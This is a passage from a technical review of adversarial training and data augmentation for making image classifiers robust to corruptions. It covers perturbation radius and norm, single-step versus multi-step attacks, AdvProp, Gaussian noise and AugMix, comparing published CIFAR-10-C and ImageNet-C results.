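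An idealised example shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the nearest error is at distance 0.33, as in the earlier calculation, but 1,000 flat, mutually perpendicular boundaries surround the image at that distance. Noise with σ = 0.1 crosses any given boundary only 0.04% of the time, but crosses at least one about 36% of the time. The error rate is hundreds of times higher than for a single half-space at the same distance.

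The MNIST model did better than the ordinary model on some random changes and worse on others. It classified 93.2% of digits correctly after random spatial distortions, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary model. With noise confined to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most, it classified 47.1% correctly, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model. Thresholding did not help in the second test, although the noise was still random.

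### Fog, contrast and the missing optimum

The argument depends on noise being independent of the direction towards the boundary. If the boundary is a plane and u is the unit vector pointing directly towards it, a corruption that changes an image by v moves the image a distance u·v towards the plane. For Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is typically about a fiftieth of the length of v. For fog, blur or contrast, v depends on the image itself, and there is no reason to expect the fraction to be so small.

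For contrast, the effect on a flat boundary can be worked out. Let s(X) be the image's distance from the plane, counted as negative on the wrong side. If lower contrast multiplies every pixel's difference from the mean by c, then

$$s(C(X)) = c\,s(X) + (1-c)\,s(m)$$

where C(X) is the faded image and m is a uniform grey image. As c falls, the result depends less on the original image and more on how the network classifies plain grey. If training increases s(X) by 0.1 but leaves s(m) unchanged, the faded image gains only 0.1c. At the strongest fading the benefit nearly vanishes.

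Kireev and colleagues' results follow this division between noise and other corruptions. At an L2 radius of 0.1, the gain averaged 29 points on the three noise corruptions and less than four on the other twelve, so noise accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism may be behind the gains on other corruptions, but caution that their setting is more complex because the training perturbations and the corruptions are so different. The theory for Gaussian noise neither predicts nor rules out the gains of 21 points on glass blur and 13 on pixelation.

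The half-space relation also cannot identify the best training radius. It takes the boundary as given, and a more distant boundary always means fewer errors under noise. In practice, accuracy on Gaussian noise peaked at a training radius of 0.2 because larger radii reduced clean accuracy too much.

Resisting worst-case perturbations can add more error than resisting random ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this in a simple regression model, where the inputs are Gaussian and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. An L2 perturbation of length ε can change the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, while a random one of the same length typically changes it by about √d times less, where d is the input dimension. As d grows, the error added by resisting nearly all random perturbations vanishes, but the error added by resisting the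 worst one does not. This makes a trade-off likely but does not locate the optimum for an image classifier.

### A gradient penalty as the explanation

Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes the loss less steep around each image. At a small radius ε, an L2 perturbation can raise the loss by at most about ε times the L2 length of the gradient, so L2 training is nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on that length. For L-infinity training, the penalty is instead on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) compared adversarial training with the matching penalty in both norms and found very similar results against attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) also reports that gradient penalties are competitive with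 adversarial training against attacks, including on ImageNet.

A gradient penalty could also explain robustness to corruptions, since a flatter loss at the clean image could stay lower well beyond the ball. Kireev and colleagues tested this explanation by training their ResNet-18 with gradient regularisation and searching for the best penalty strength. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10.

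| Test images | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | L2 training, 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 75.1 | 86.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 63.5 | 77.2 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 79.8 | 89.9 |
| Elastic | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.9 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 68.1 | 63.5 |
| All corruptions | 74.6 | 78.3 | 83.4 |

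L2 training and the gradient penalty both help most with noise and reduce accuracy on fog and contrast. But the penalty lowered clean accuracy slightly more than L2 training did, achieved less than half of its average gain, and barely helped with defocus blur or elastic transformation. (Another table in the same paper lists the penalty's average as 78.8%, which hardly changes the comparison.) Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation cannot explain the full benefit of adversarial training.

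One reason may be that the penalty controls the slope of the loss only at the clean image. Adversarial training, even with a single step, computes the loss at the perturbed image, so it also accounts for any steepening between the two images.

The penalty's poor score could also be partly a failure of optimisation. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that its success depends heavily on the network's activation function. ReLU, the usual choice in residual networks, sets negative values to zero and so has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps. GeLU is a smooth alternative. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and attacked them at an L-infinity radius of 4/255:

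| Activation | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ReLU | Adversarial | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GeLU | Gradient penalty | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| GeLU | Adversarial | 59.3 | 32.6 |

The penalty nearly matched adversarial training with GeLU but ruined the network with ReLU, which the PreAct ResNet-18 normally uses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, whereas Kireev and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.1. A network with a smooth activation such as GeLU and a better-suited optimiser might therefore have scored above 78% on CIFAR-10-C.

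For now, Kireev and colleagues' result is evidence against the gradient penalty as a full explanation, but a flatter loss may still account for a good part of the gain. The ReLU network failed at a penalty strength meant for attacks of 4/255, but the best radii for corruptions are much smaller, and a weaker penalty may be easier to optimise. Training one GeLU network with each method on CIFAR-10 and testing both on corruptions would be a fairer comparison.

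### L2 and L-infinity perturbations in a Gaussian model

None of this theory favours one norm for corruptions. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, compare the two norms in a simplified setting where they can calculate accuracy exactly. Each example has a core feature that always matches its label and a spurious feature that usually does, as when most photographs of water birds have water in the background. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only half the time. Both features follow Gaussian distributions.

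Because repeated attacks during training are hard to analyse, they fit one linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb the data, then fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They set the L2 radius to √d times the L-infinity radius, so that both perturbations have the same maximum L2 length.

L-infinity perturbations improved test accuracy under a wide range of conditions when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training. When it was highly reliable, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn. L2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement, and both norms could do harm when the spurious feature was both highly reliable and easier to learn. The norms probably differ partly because an L-infinity attack shifts both features equally, which matters more for the feature with the smaller weight, while an L2 attack shifts each in proportion to its weight.

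Simulations with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the data anew at every step, gave similar results. Wang and colleagues found an advantage for L-infinity, while Kireev and colleagues found L2 slightly better on image corruptions, but the two results do not conflict. Wang and colleagues simulated a linear classifier with two input dimensions, where the L2 and L-infinity balls differ far less than they do for images. Their test data also changes how often a background cue agrees with the label, while fog and noise degrade the image itself. After L-infinity training, a network could rely less on backgrounds and still be no better at recognising a bird in fog.

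## Effects of the training procedure

Besides the radius and norm, adversarial training requires choosing how many steps the attack takes, how many training images to perturb and how long to train. Most experiments on these choices report only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Corruption scores come mainly from Kireev and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10 and from two papers that tested AdvProp on ImageNet. The training procedure made much less difference than the radius on CIFAR-10 but mattered a good deal on ImageNet.

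### One attack step or several

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, coined the term "catastrophic overfitting". They made single-step FGSM training work by starting the attack from a random point in the perturbation ball. Catastrophic overfitting was more likely when the attack started from zero or took too large a step, and with some learning-rate schedules and numbers of epochs. To guard against it, they measured multi-step accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it fell.

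Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, watched a collapse happen. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tracked what they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

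Here η is a random point in the ball. If the loss is linear across the ball, the alignment is 1 and a single step finds the worst perturbation. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. When the alignment is that low, the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the rest of the ball, so the single step misses the harmful perturbations and training no longer corrects for them.

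A large radius makes this more likely. For a perturbation of length r in direction v,

$$\ell(x+rv) \approx \ell(x) + r\,g\cdot v + \tfrac{r^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. A single-step attack uses only the term in r. The neglected term grows with r², so its size relative to the linear term is proportional to r. With the same curvature, the relative error at 1/255 is an eighth of the error at 8/255.

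Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step and multi-step training gave almost the same robustness to attacks for L-infinity radii up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The best radii for CIFAR-10-C are well inside the CIFAR-10 range. An L-infinity radius of 1/255 is a sixth of the limit, and an L2 radius of 0.1 is about a thirteenth of the largest L2 norm possible within the 6/255 limit. A single step should therefore be enough, although this evidence is about attacks rather than corruptions. Kireev and colleagues rely on it and don't report corruption scores for one-step and ten-step training at the same radius.

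Training length is a possible complication, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs and Kireev and colleagues for 150, and a collapse can come late. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. However, Kireev and colleagues' best L2 network had not collapsed, since it was far more resistant than an ordinary network to an attack with 100 steps and five restarts.

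Catastrophic overfitting is also unlikely to explain the poor corruption score at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, because Kireev and colleagues used ten steps there. But the number of steps therefore changed along with the radius. In the L2 sweep, the score rises and falls in the same way, apparently with a single step throughout.

A collapsed network might do badly on corruptions even if its clean accuracy looks normal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies slight noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks, so it is only a guess that a collapsed ResNet would fail on noise corruptions for the same reason.

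### Remedies for larger radii

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it helps by making them shorter. With a step size of α, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

With a random start and the recommended step of 1.25ε, the FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.89ε√d, so a nominal radius of 8/255 behaves more like 7/255. In a test with early stopping, FGSM from zero with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% from zero with the full step of 8/255. A random start raised the largest usable radius only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero.

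GradAlign adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. This prevented the collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255, but took about three times as long as FGSM training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another fix: running a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse begins. The network then recovers, even without random starts.

More recent work varies the step size. *SORA* (2026) describes collapsed networks that resist single-step perturbations of some sizes but not others. One such network did well at 6/255 and badly at 2/255 because it had fitted the perturbations used in training. The paper's method therefore draws a random step for each pixel value and lowers the upper limit on the step size when the loss curves sharply. It estimates the curvature from gradients that training already computes, so it adds negligible computation.

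These papers evaluate their remedies by clean accuracy and resistance to attack. The remedies matter to someone who wants a large radius for security, but the problem they solve is unlikely to arise at a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Mixing clean and adversarial images

Perturbing only some of the training images is another way to protect clean accuracy. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at several L-infinity radii with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images perturbed, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Perturbing every image worked about as well as perturbing 75% and slightly better than perturbing 25% or 50%.

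This is plausible at such small radii, where an adversarial image is nearly the same as the clean one. Gaussian augmentation changes images far more, and Kireev and colleagues did gain from leaving half of the images clean when they used it.

AdvProp mixes the two kinds of image differently. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, blamed the usual loss of clean accuracy on batch normalisation, which rescales each activation h inside the network:

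$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

During training, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of h over the batch, and γ and β are learned. At test time, the network uses running averages of μ and s. Adversarial images produce different activations from clean ones, so averages over a batch containing both fit neither well.

AdvProp avoids this problem by using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. For each clean batch, it creates adversarial images by attacking the network with the adversarial layers in use. It then runs each set of images through its own layers and adds the two losses. Both sets share all other weights.

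Kireev and colleagues compared AdvProp with their tuned networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | L-infinity | AdvProp | L2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 93.3 | 94.7 | 93.6 |
| Severity 1 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Severity 2 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Severity 3 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| Severity 4 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Severity 5 | 71.2 | 69.5 | 71.8 |
| All corruptions | 82.7 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

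AdvProp scores 0.2 points higher than plain L-infinity training, a difference that could easily come from the random seed. Its advantages are clearer on clean images, where it is 1.4 points more accurate, and on fog, where it loses much less accuracy. It is weaker at the highest corruption severity and takes up to 50% longer to train than perturbing every image. Kireev and colleagues conclude that plain adversarial training is simpler and does about as well.

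### AdvProp on ImageNet

That conclusion may not carry over to ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNets, a family of networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7, and measured mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C. They also tried plain mixing, in which clean and adversarial images share normalisation layers, on the two largest networks.

| Network | Ordinary | Plain mixing | AdvProp |
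| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B0 | 70.7 | | 66.2 |
| B2 | 64.1 | | 61.4 |
| B4 | 60.7 | | 58.6 |
| B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

AdvProp lowered the error of every network and raised B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. B7 gained 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, of which 3.4 came from plain mixing and 3.1 from the separate normalisation.

These gains look much larger than the improvement of less than one point that Kireev and colleagues got from L2 training on ImageNet-100. Xie and colleagues also used much larger radii, from 1/255 to 4/255 in the L-infinity norm, which is 20 to 80 times the best L-infinity radius on ImageNet-100. Separate normalisation probably makes such large radii usable, because it avoids most of the loss of clean accuracy that otherwise cancels their benefit. Kireev and colleagues report no AdvProp network for ImageNet-100, so their results don't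 show whether a tuned small radius would match AdvProp there.

The best attack strength depended on the size of the network, at least for clean accuracy:

| Radius and steps | B0 | B2 | B4 | B6 | B7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255, one step | 77.6 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.0 |
| 2/255, three steps | 77.4 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 85.0 |
| 3/255, four steps | 77.3 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
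| 4/255, five steps | 77.1 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |

The small networks did best with the weakest attack and the large ones with the strongest. At 6/255 with seven steps, EfficientNet-B7 improved again, to 85.3%, while plain mixing did slightly worse than before. This is consistent with the idea that a radius too large for a ResNet-18 can suit a bigger network. But the differences are at most half a percentage point, and Xie and colleagues changed the radius and the number of steps together and did not repeat the comparison on corrupted images.

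Clean accuracy depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the perturbation size. Plain mixing at 4/255 raised B7's clean accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered that of a ResNet-200, a very deep residual network, by 1.4 points. AdvProp raised the ResNet-200's clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

### Fewer steps, images and epochs

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for parts of AdvProp that a user could remove. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and, unusually, evaluated each change on ImageNet-C. Training compute is given relative to ordinary training.

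| Training | Cost | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 | 58.5 |
| AdvProp, five steps, 105 epochs | 7 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| AdvProp, five steps, 15 epochs | 1 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| AdvProp, one step, 105 epochs | 3 | 77.5 | 54.3 |
| AdvProp, one step, 35 epochs | 1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| One step, 20% adversarial images | 1.2 | 76.6 | 56.8 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 | 56.4 |

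Mei and colleagues label the last column mCE, but it is probably a plain average error. Xie and colleagues report an mCE of 74.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50, while Rusak and colleagues found a plain error of about 61% for the same kind of model.

Reducing the number of attack steps from five to one increased clean accuracy by half a point and the error on corrupted images by 2.3 points, so a single step is not always enough for robustness to corruptions. However, the perturbation radius may also have changed, since Xie and colleagues paired one step with a radius of 1/255 and five steps with 4/255.

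Perturbing a fifth of the images, without also training on their clean copies, gained 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 for one-step AdvProp. A larger share of adversarial images therefore helps on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10. Fast AdvProp also reuses the gradient from the attack to update the weights, and trains for fewer epochs to reduce its compute to that of ordinary training.

Both versions of AdvProp that were shortened only by cutting epochs, to match the compute of ordinary training, did worse than ordinary training on clean and corrupted images.

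### Long training and changing radii

Training for too long can also cause robust overfitting, a gradual decline in accuracy on attacked test images that Rice and co-workers drew attention to in 2020. This is separate from catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness collapses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that models trained with FGSM and GradAlign lost a little robustness after 30 epochs, but their robustness did not collapse even after 200.

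The usual remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best under attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) adds a penalty that makes the network's output change evenly along each perturbation. With this method, early stopping made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the best version had 51.3% accuracy under a 20-step L-infinity attack and the final version had 51.0%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 29.2% and 28.6%.

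It is less clear whether early stopping helps with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues evaluated only the final network, so an earlier checkpoint might have done better. The checkpoint that best resists adversarial attacks may not be the best for corruptions, just as the best perturbation radius differs between the two.

Early stopping is a poor fix for a training run that collapses. With a perturbation size of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.2% accuracy under PGD by stopping random-start FGSM early, compared with 30.7% from ten-step training. Stopping early also often greatly reduced clean accuracy.

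Another method, MMA, gives each image its own radius based on the image's distance from the decision boundary. Wang and Liu list its results for a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.5% and 49.9% for ordinary PGD training with averaged weights. A smaller radius would also raise clean accuracy and reduce resistance to attack, so MMA may suit corruptions better than one would expect from its AutoAttack score, though only corruption scores could confirm this.

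The corruption scores above all come from training at a fixed radius, so they are not direct evidence about schedules that raise the radius gradually. Such a schedule is less useful at a radius of 0.1 than at 8/255, because the full perturbation at 0.1 is already mild. Some researchers have instead strengthened the attack over time, using FGSM early in training and PGD later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that this can take as much computation as using PGD throughout.

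Xie and colleagues trained networks adversarially for 175 epochs and then on clean images. B3 reached 81.5% clean accuracy this way, compared with 78.2% after adversarial training alone and 81.7% after ordinary training. B7 reached 84.8%, slightly above its 84.5% with ordinary training. They suspected that the clean phase partly overwrites what the networks learn in the adversarial phase. They reported only clean accuracy for these networks.

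Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a network that has already been trained in the standard way. It could greatly reduce the compute needed to search over perturbation radii, since every run would start from the same network. Kireev and colleagues trained their L2 and L-infinity networks from random weights, so their best radii may not be the best ones for fine-tuning.

### Training time

Kireev and colleagues timed their ResNet-18 runs on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor:

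| Training | CIFAR-10, 150 epochs | ImageNet-100, 100 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.8 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Single-step, L2 or L-infinity | 1.3 hours | 5.8 hours |

The increase is 50% to 60%, although a single-step attack doubles the number of gradient computations. One likely reason is that the attack needs the gradient only for the image, not for the weights.

If each further step also adds about half an hour on CIFAR-10, ten-step training at one radius would take nearly six hours. Training at all eight L2 radii on CIFAR-10 takes about ten hours with one step and would take about 46 hours with ten. On ImageNet-100, training at the four L2 radii takes about 23 hours with one step.

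A more computationally demanding attack does not guarantee a better result. Fast PAT, the earlier method based on perceptual distance, took 9.4 hours to train on CIFAR-10. It scored 80.6% on corrupted images in one of Kireev and colleagues' tables and 82.4% in another, both below the 83.4% that single-step L2 training reached in 1.3 hours.

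## Comparison and combination with noise and data augmentation

Kireev and colleagues call small-radius adversarial training a "strong baseline" and compare it with several kinds of data augmentation, which they tuned on the same networks and benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C, L2 training at a radius of 0.1 scored within two points of the best noise augmentation and about three points below AugMix. On ImageNet-100-C, it scored 4 to 11 points below every augmentation they tried except noise added to every image.

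### An average over a sphere

Gaussian augmentation looks like a cheap substitute for adversarial training, since it also adds small changes to the pixels but needs no attack. The two methods minimise different quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sigma\sqrt{d}}\;\ell(x+\delta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)$$

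The approximation on the left holds because the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√d. With σ = 0.05 on a CIFAR-10 image, this length is almost always between 2.6 and 2.9. Noise augmentation therefore averages the loss over a thin shell around the image and does not constrain the loss closer to the image, whereas adversarial training limits the loss throughout its ball, as long as the attack finds the maximum.

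For small perturbations, the two quantities are roughly

$$\ell(x)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell(x)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss at x, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries. The gradient drops out of the average because noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. As in the half-space model, noise must therefore be much longer than a worst-case perturbation to have a similar effect. The best settings on CIFAR-10 were σ = 0.05 with noise on every image, σ = 0.1 with noise on half of them, and an L2 radius of 0.1. The noise was 28 to 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

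### Overfitting to one noise level

A network trained on only one noise level can perform worse at lower levels. Kireev and colleagues call this σ-overfitting. To measure it, they recorded the average loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images after adding noise with σ between 0 and 0.1. The network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image had its lowest loss just below σ = 0.05 and a higher loss on both cleaner and noisier images. The L2-trained network did not show this pattern.

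Leaving half of each batch clean largely solved the problem on CIFAR-10. The table breaks down the CIFAR-10-C accuracies, in per cent. The last two columns average the scores for individual corruptions.

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Three noises | Other twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 80.1 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 89.8 | 83.9 |
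| L2, 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

Mixing in clean images helped most with blur. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 82.2% on motion blur and from 76.0% to 85.2% on zoom blur.

Varying the noise level may not be enough by itself. Ford and colleagues trained their network on a range of noise levels, which Kireev and colleagues describe as a compromise between their own two schemes. But the network scored 71.6% on motion blur and 77.2% on zoom blur, much closer to the scores of the network trained with noise on every image. The two studies used different architectures, so this only weakly suggests that the fully clean images matter.

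On ImageNet-100-C, training with noise on every image gave 46.7% accuracy, below the 47.5% of ordinary training. Training with noise on half the images gave 55.2%, and L2 adversarial training gave 48.4%. Noise on half the images lowered clean accuracy to 83.8%, from 86.6% with ordinary training.

Kireev and colleagues found stronger σ-overfitting on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, and mixing in clean images did not remove it completely. The mixed network's loss was about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45, so it handled moderate noise worse than heavy noise. They also attribute the 46.7% score to σ-overfitting. This explanation is less convincing, because the best σ when every image had noise added was 0.001, the smallest they tried and only a quarter of the step between adjacent values in an 8-bit image. A difference of 0.8 points between two single runs at such a low noise level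 could be chance.

### Scoring noise-trained networks on noise

Gaussian augmentation breaks Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions, so Kireev and colleagues print its results in grey and leave them out of the ranking. They argue that removing only Gaussian noise from the score would not be enough, since training on it also helps with shot and impulse noise.

Rusak and colleagues are more willing to count such results. They put a score in brackets if training included a test corruption, report a second average that leaves out the noise corruptions, and train another network on speckle noise, which is a validation corruption but not a test corruption. The table gives their ImageNet-C accuracies for a ResNet-50, in per cent. Stylised images have their textures replaced by style transfer, and adversarial noise training (ANT) uses noise from a generator that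 learns to mislead the classifier.

| Training | All corruptions | Without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Stylised images | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| ANT | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| ANT and stylised images | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training with Gaussian noise beats AugMix by 1.1 points on the full benchmark but loses by 3.3 points when the noise corruptions are excluded. It still gains 4.8 points over ordinary training on corruptions that contain no added noise, so its benefit doesn't come only from training on noise similar to the test's.

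Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary network with noise on half of each batch. They found that σ had to be about 0.5, far above the levels in most earlier work. Drawing σ from a set of five lower values gave almost the same overall score but only 45.2% when noise corruptions were excluded.

Training on noise does not always improve robustness to other corruptions. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* reports that vision transformers fine-tuned on blur or noise improved on the same family of corruptions but neither improved nor got worse on others.

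On CIFAR-10-C, half-noise training's entire lead over L2 training comes from the three noise corruptions, and the two methods are level on the other twelve. L2 training reaches that level without using any of the test corruptions, which supports Kireev and colleagues' claim. Excluding the noise corruptions would also bias the comparison, because most of L2 training's gain comes from them too.

Someone who already knows that their camera produces noisy images has no reason to follow the rule against training on test corruptions.

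### AugMix and DeepAugment on CIFAR-10-C

AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as rotation and posterising, to copies of an image and blends the results. Its optional consistency loss compares the network's predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the original and two augmented versions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_0,p_1,p_2)=\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,\bar p), \qquad \bar p=\tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

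KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero when all three predictions agree. DeepAugment instead passes images through an image-to-image network and distorts the network's internal activations, which produces a wide variety of altered images.

Kireev and colleagues combined these augmentations with adversarial training. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. RLAT is their relaxed version of adversarial training with a learned perceptual distance.

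| Augmentation | No adversarial training | With L-infinity | With L2 | With RLAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips and crops only | 74.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| DeepAugment | 85.3 | | | 87.8 |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |

Both augmentations without adversarial training beat L2 training alone. AugMix also keeps clean accuracy at 95.0%, compared with 93.6% for L2 training. L2 training adds 8.8 points to flips and crops, 1.7 to AugMix, and 0.4 to AugMix with its consistency loss. The 1.7 may be slightly too high, because another table in the same paper lists AugMix at 86.9%, which matches the average of its scores by severity. The 0.4-point gain is barely larger than the expected variation between single runs.

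The shrinking gain suggests that the consistency loss and adversarial training have largely overlapping effects. Both discourage the network from changing its prediction when an image changes but its label does not. Adding L2 adversarial training to AugMix with the consistency loss therefore improves accuracy only slightly.

RLAT provides the best available evidence on whether a better distance than L2 would help, and it suggests that the distance matters little. Its small lead over L2 training shrinks to less than 0.2 points on the twelve corruptions other than noise. Over all fifteen, the lead is 0.2 points with AugMix and 0.6 when training also includes the consistency loss. If the perceptual distance were the cause, the extra gain on noise would be surprising, because that distance tracks the error rate worst on noise. RLAT may instead help because perturbing several layers at once is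 a stronger form of regularisation.

Adding RLAT to AugMix improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The expected calibration error fell from 6.9% to 4.5%, or from 3.2% to 1.3% after temperature rescaling. When AugMix was combined with the consistency loss, adding RLAT lowered the error from 6.5% to 5.4%.

### Augmentation on ImageNet-100

ANT is a cross between noise augmentation and adversarial training. A small generator network with weights φ turns random numbers into noise, and the classifier and generator train against each other:

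$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

The adversary chooses a noise distribution, p_φ, rather than a separate perturbation for each image. The noise is independent across pixels in the basic version, but in the 3×3 version it can be correlated between neighbouring pixels, as in falling snow. Half of each batch stays clean, and part of the rest gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to that noise.

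Learned adversarial noise is much more damaging than Gaussian noise of the same length. For an ordinary ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues found that the median length needed to cause an error was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 15.7 with adversarial noise. After training with the basic version of ANT, the medians rose to 136.7 and 95.4.

Kireev and colleagues tested the 3×3 version, AugMix and stylised images on ImageNet-100-C. They combined these methods with RLAT and reported no combinations with L2 training, so we can only roughly estimate from these results what L2 training would add. Values are accuracy in per cent.

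| Augmentation | Clean | Corrupted | Clean, with RLAT | Corrupted, with RLAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips and crops only | 86.6 | 47.5 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| AugMix | 86.7 | 52.3 | 86.8 | 54.8 |
| Stylised images | 86.6 | 53.7 | 86.5 | 54.3 |
| ANT | 85.9 | 57.7 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.4 | 59.3 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

The consistency loss matters far more on this dataset than on CIFAR-10, adding seven points to AugMix. AugMix with this loss gains 11.8 points over ordinary training, compared with 0.9 for L2 training, and also improves clean accuracy. L2 training is therefore hard to defend as a strong baseline here.

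Adversarial training is more useful as an addition to AugMix than as a replacement for it. RLAT adds 2.5 points to AugMix without the consistency loss and 1.8 with it, compared with 1.3 when added to flips and crops. However, RLAT lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points when combined with AugMix and the consistency loss. It adds only 0.6 points to stylised images or ANT, which could be due to chance. Kireev and colleagues searched for the radius again for each combination, with some grids going down to 0.005, because the best radius may change with augmentation.

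### When augmentations resemble the test corruptions

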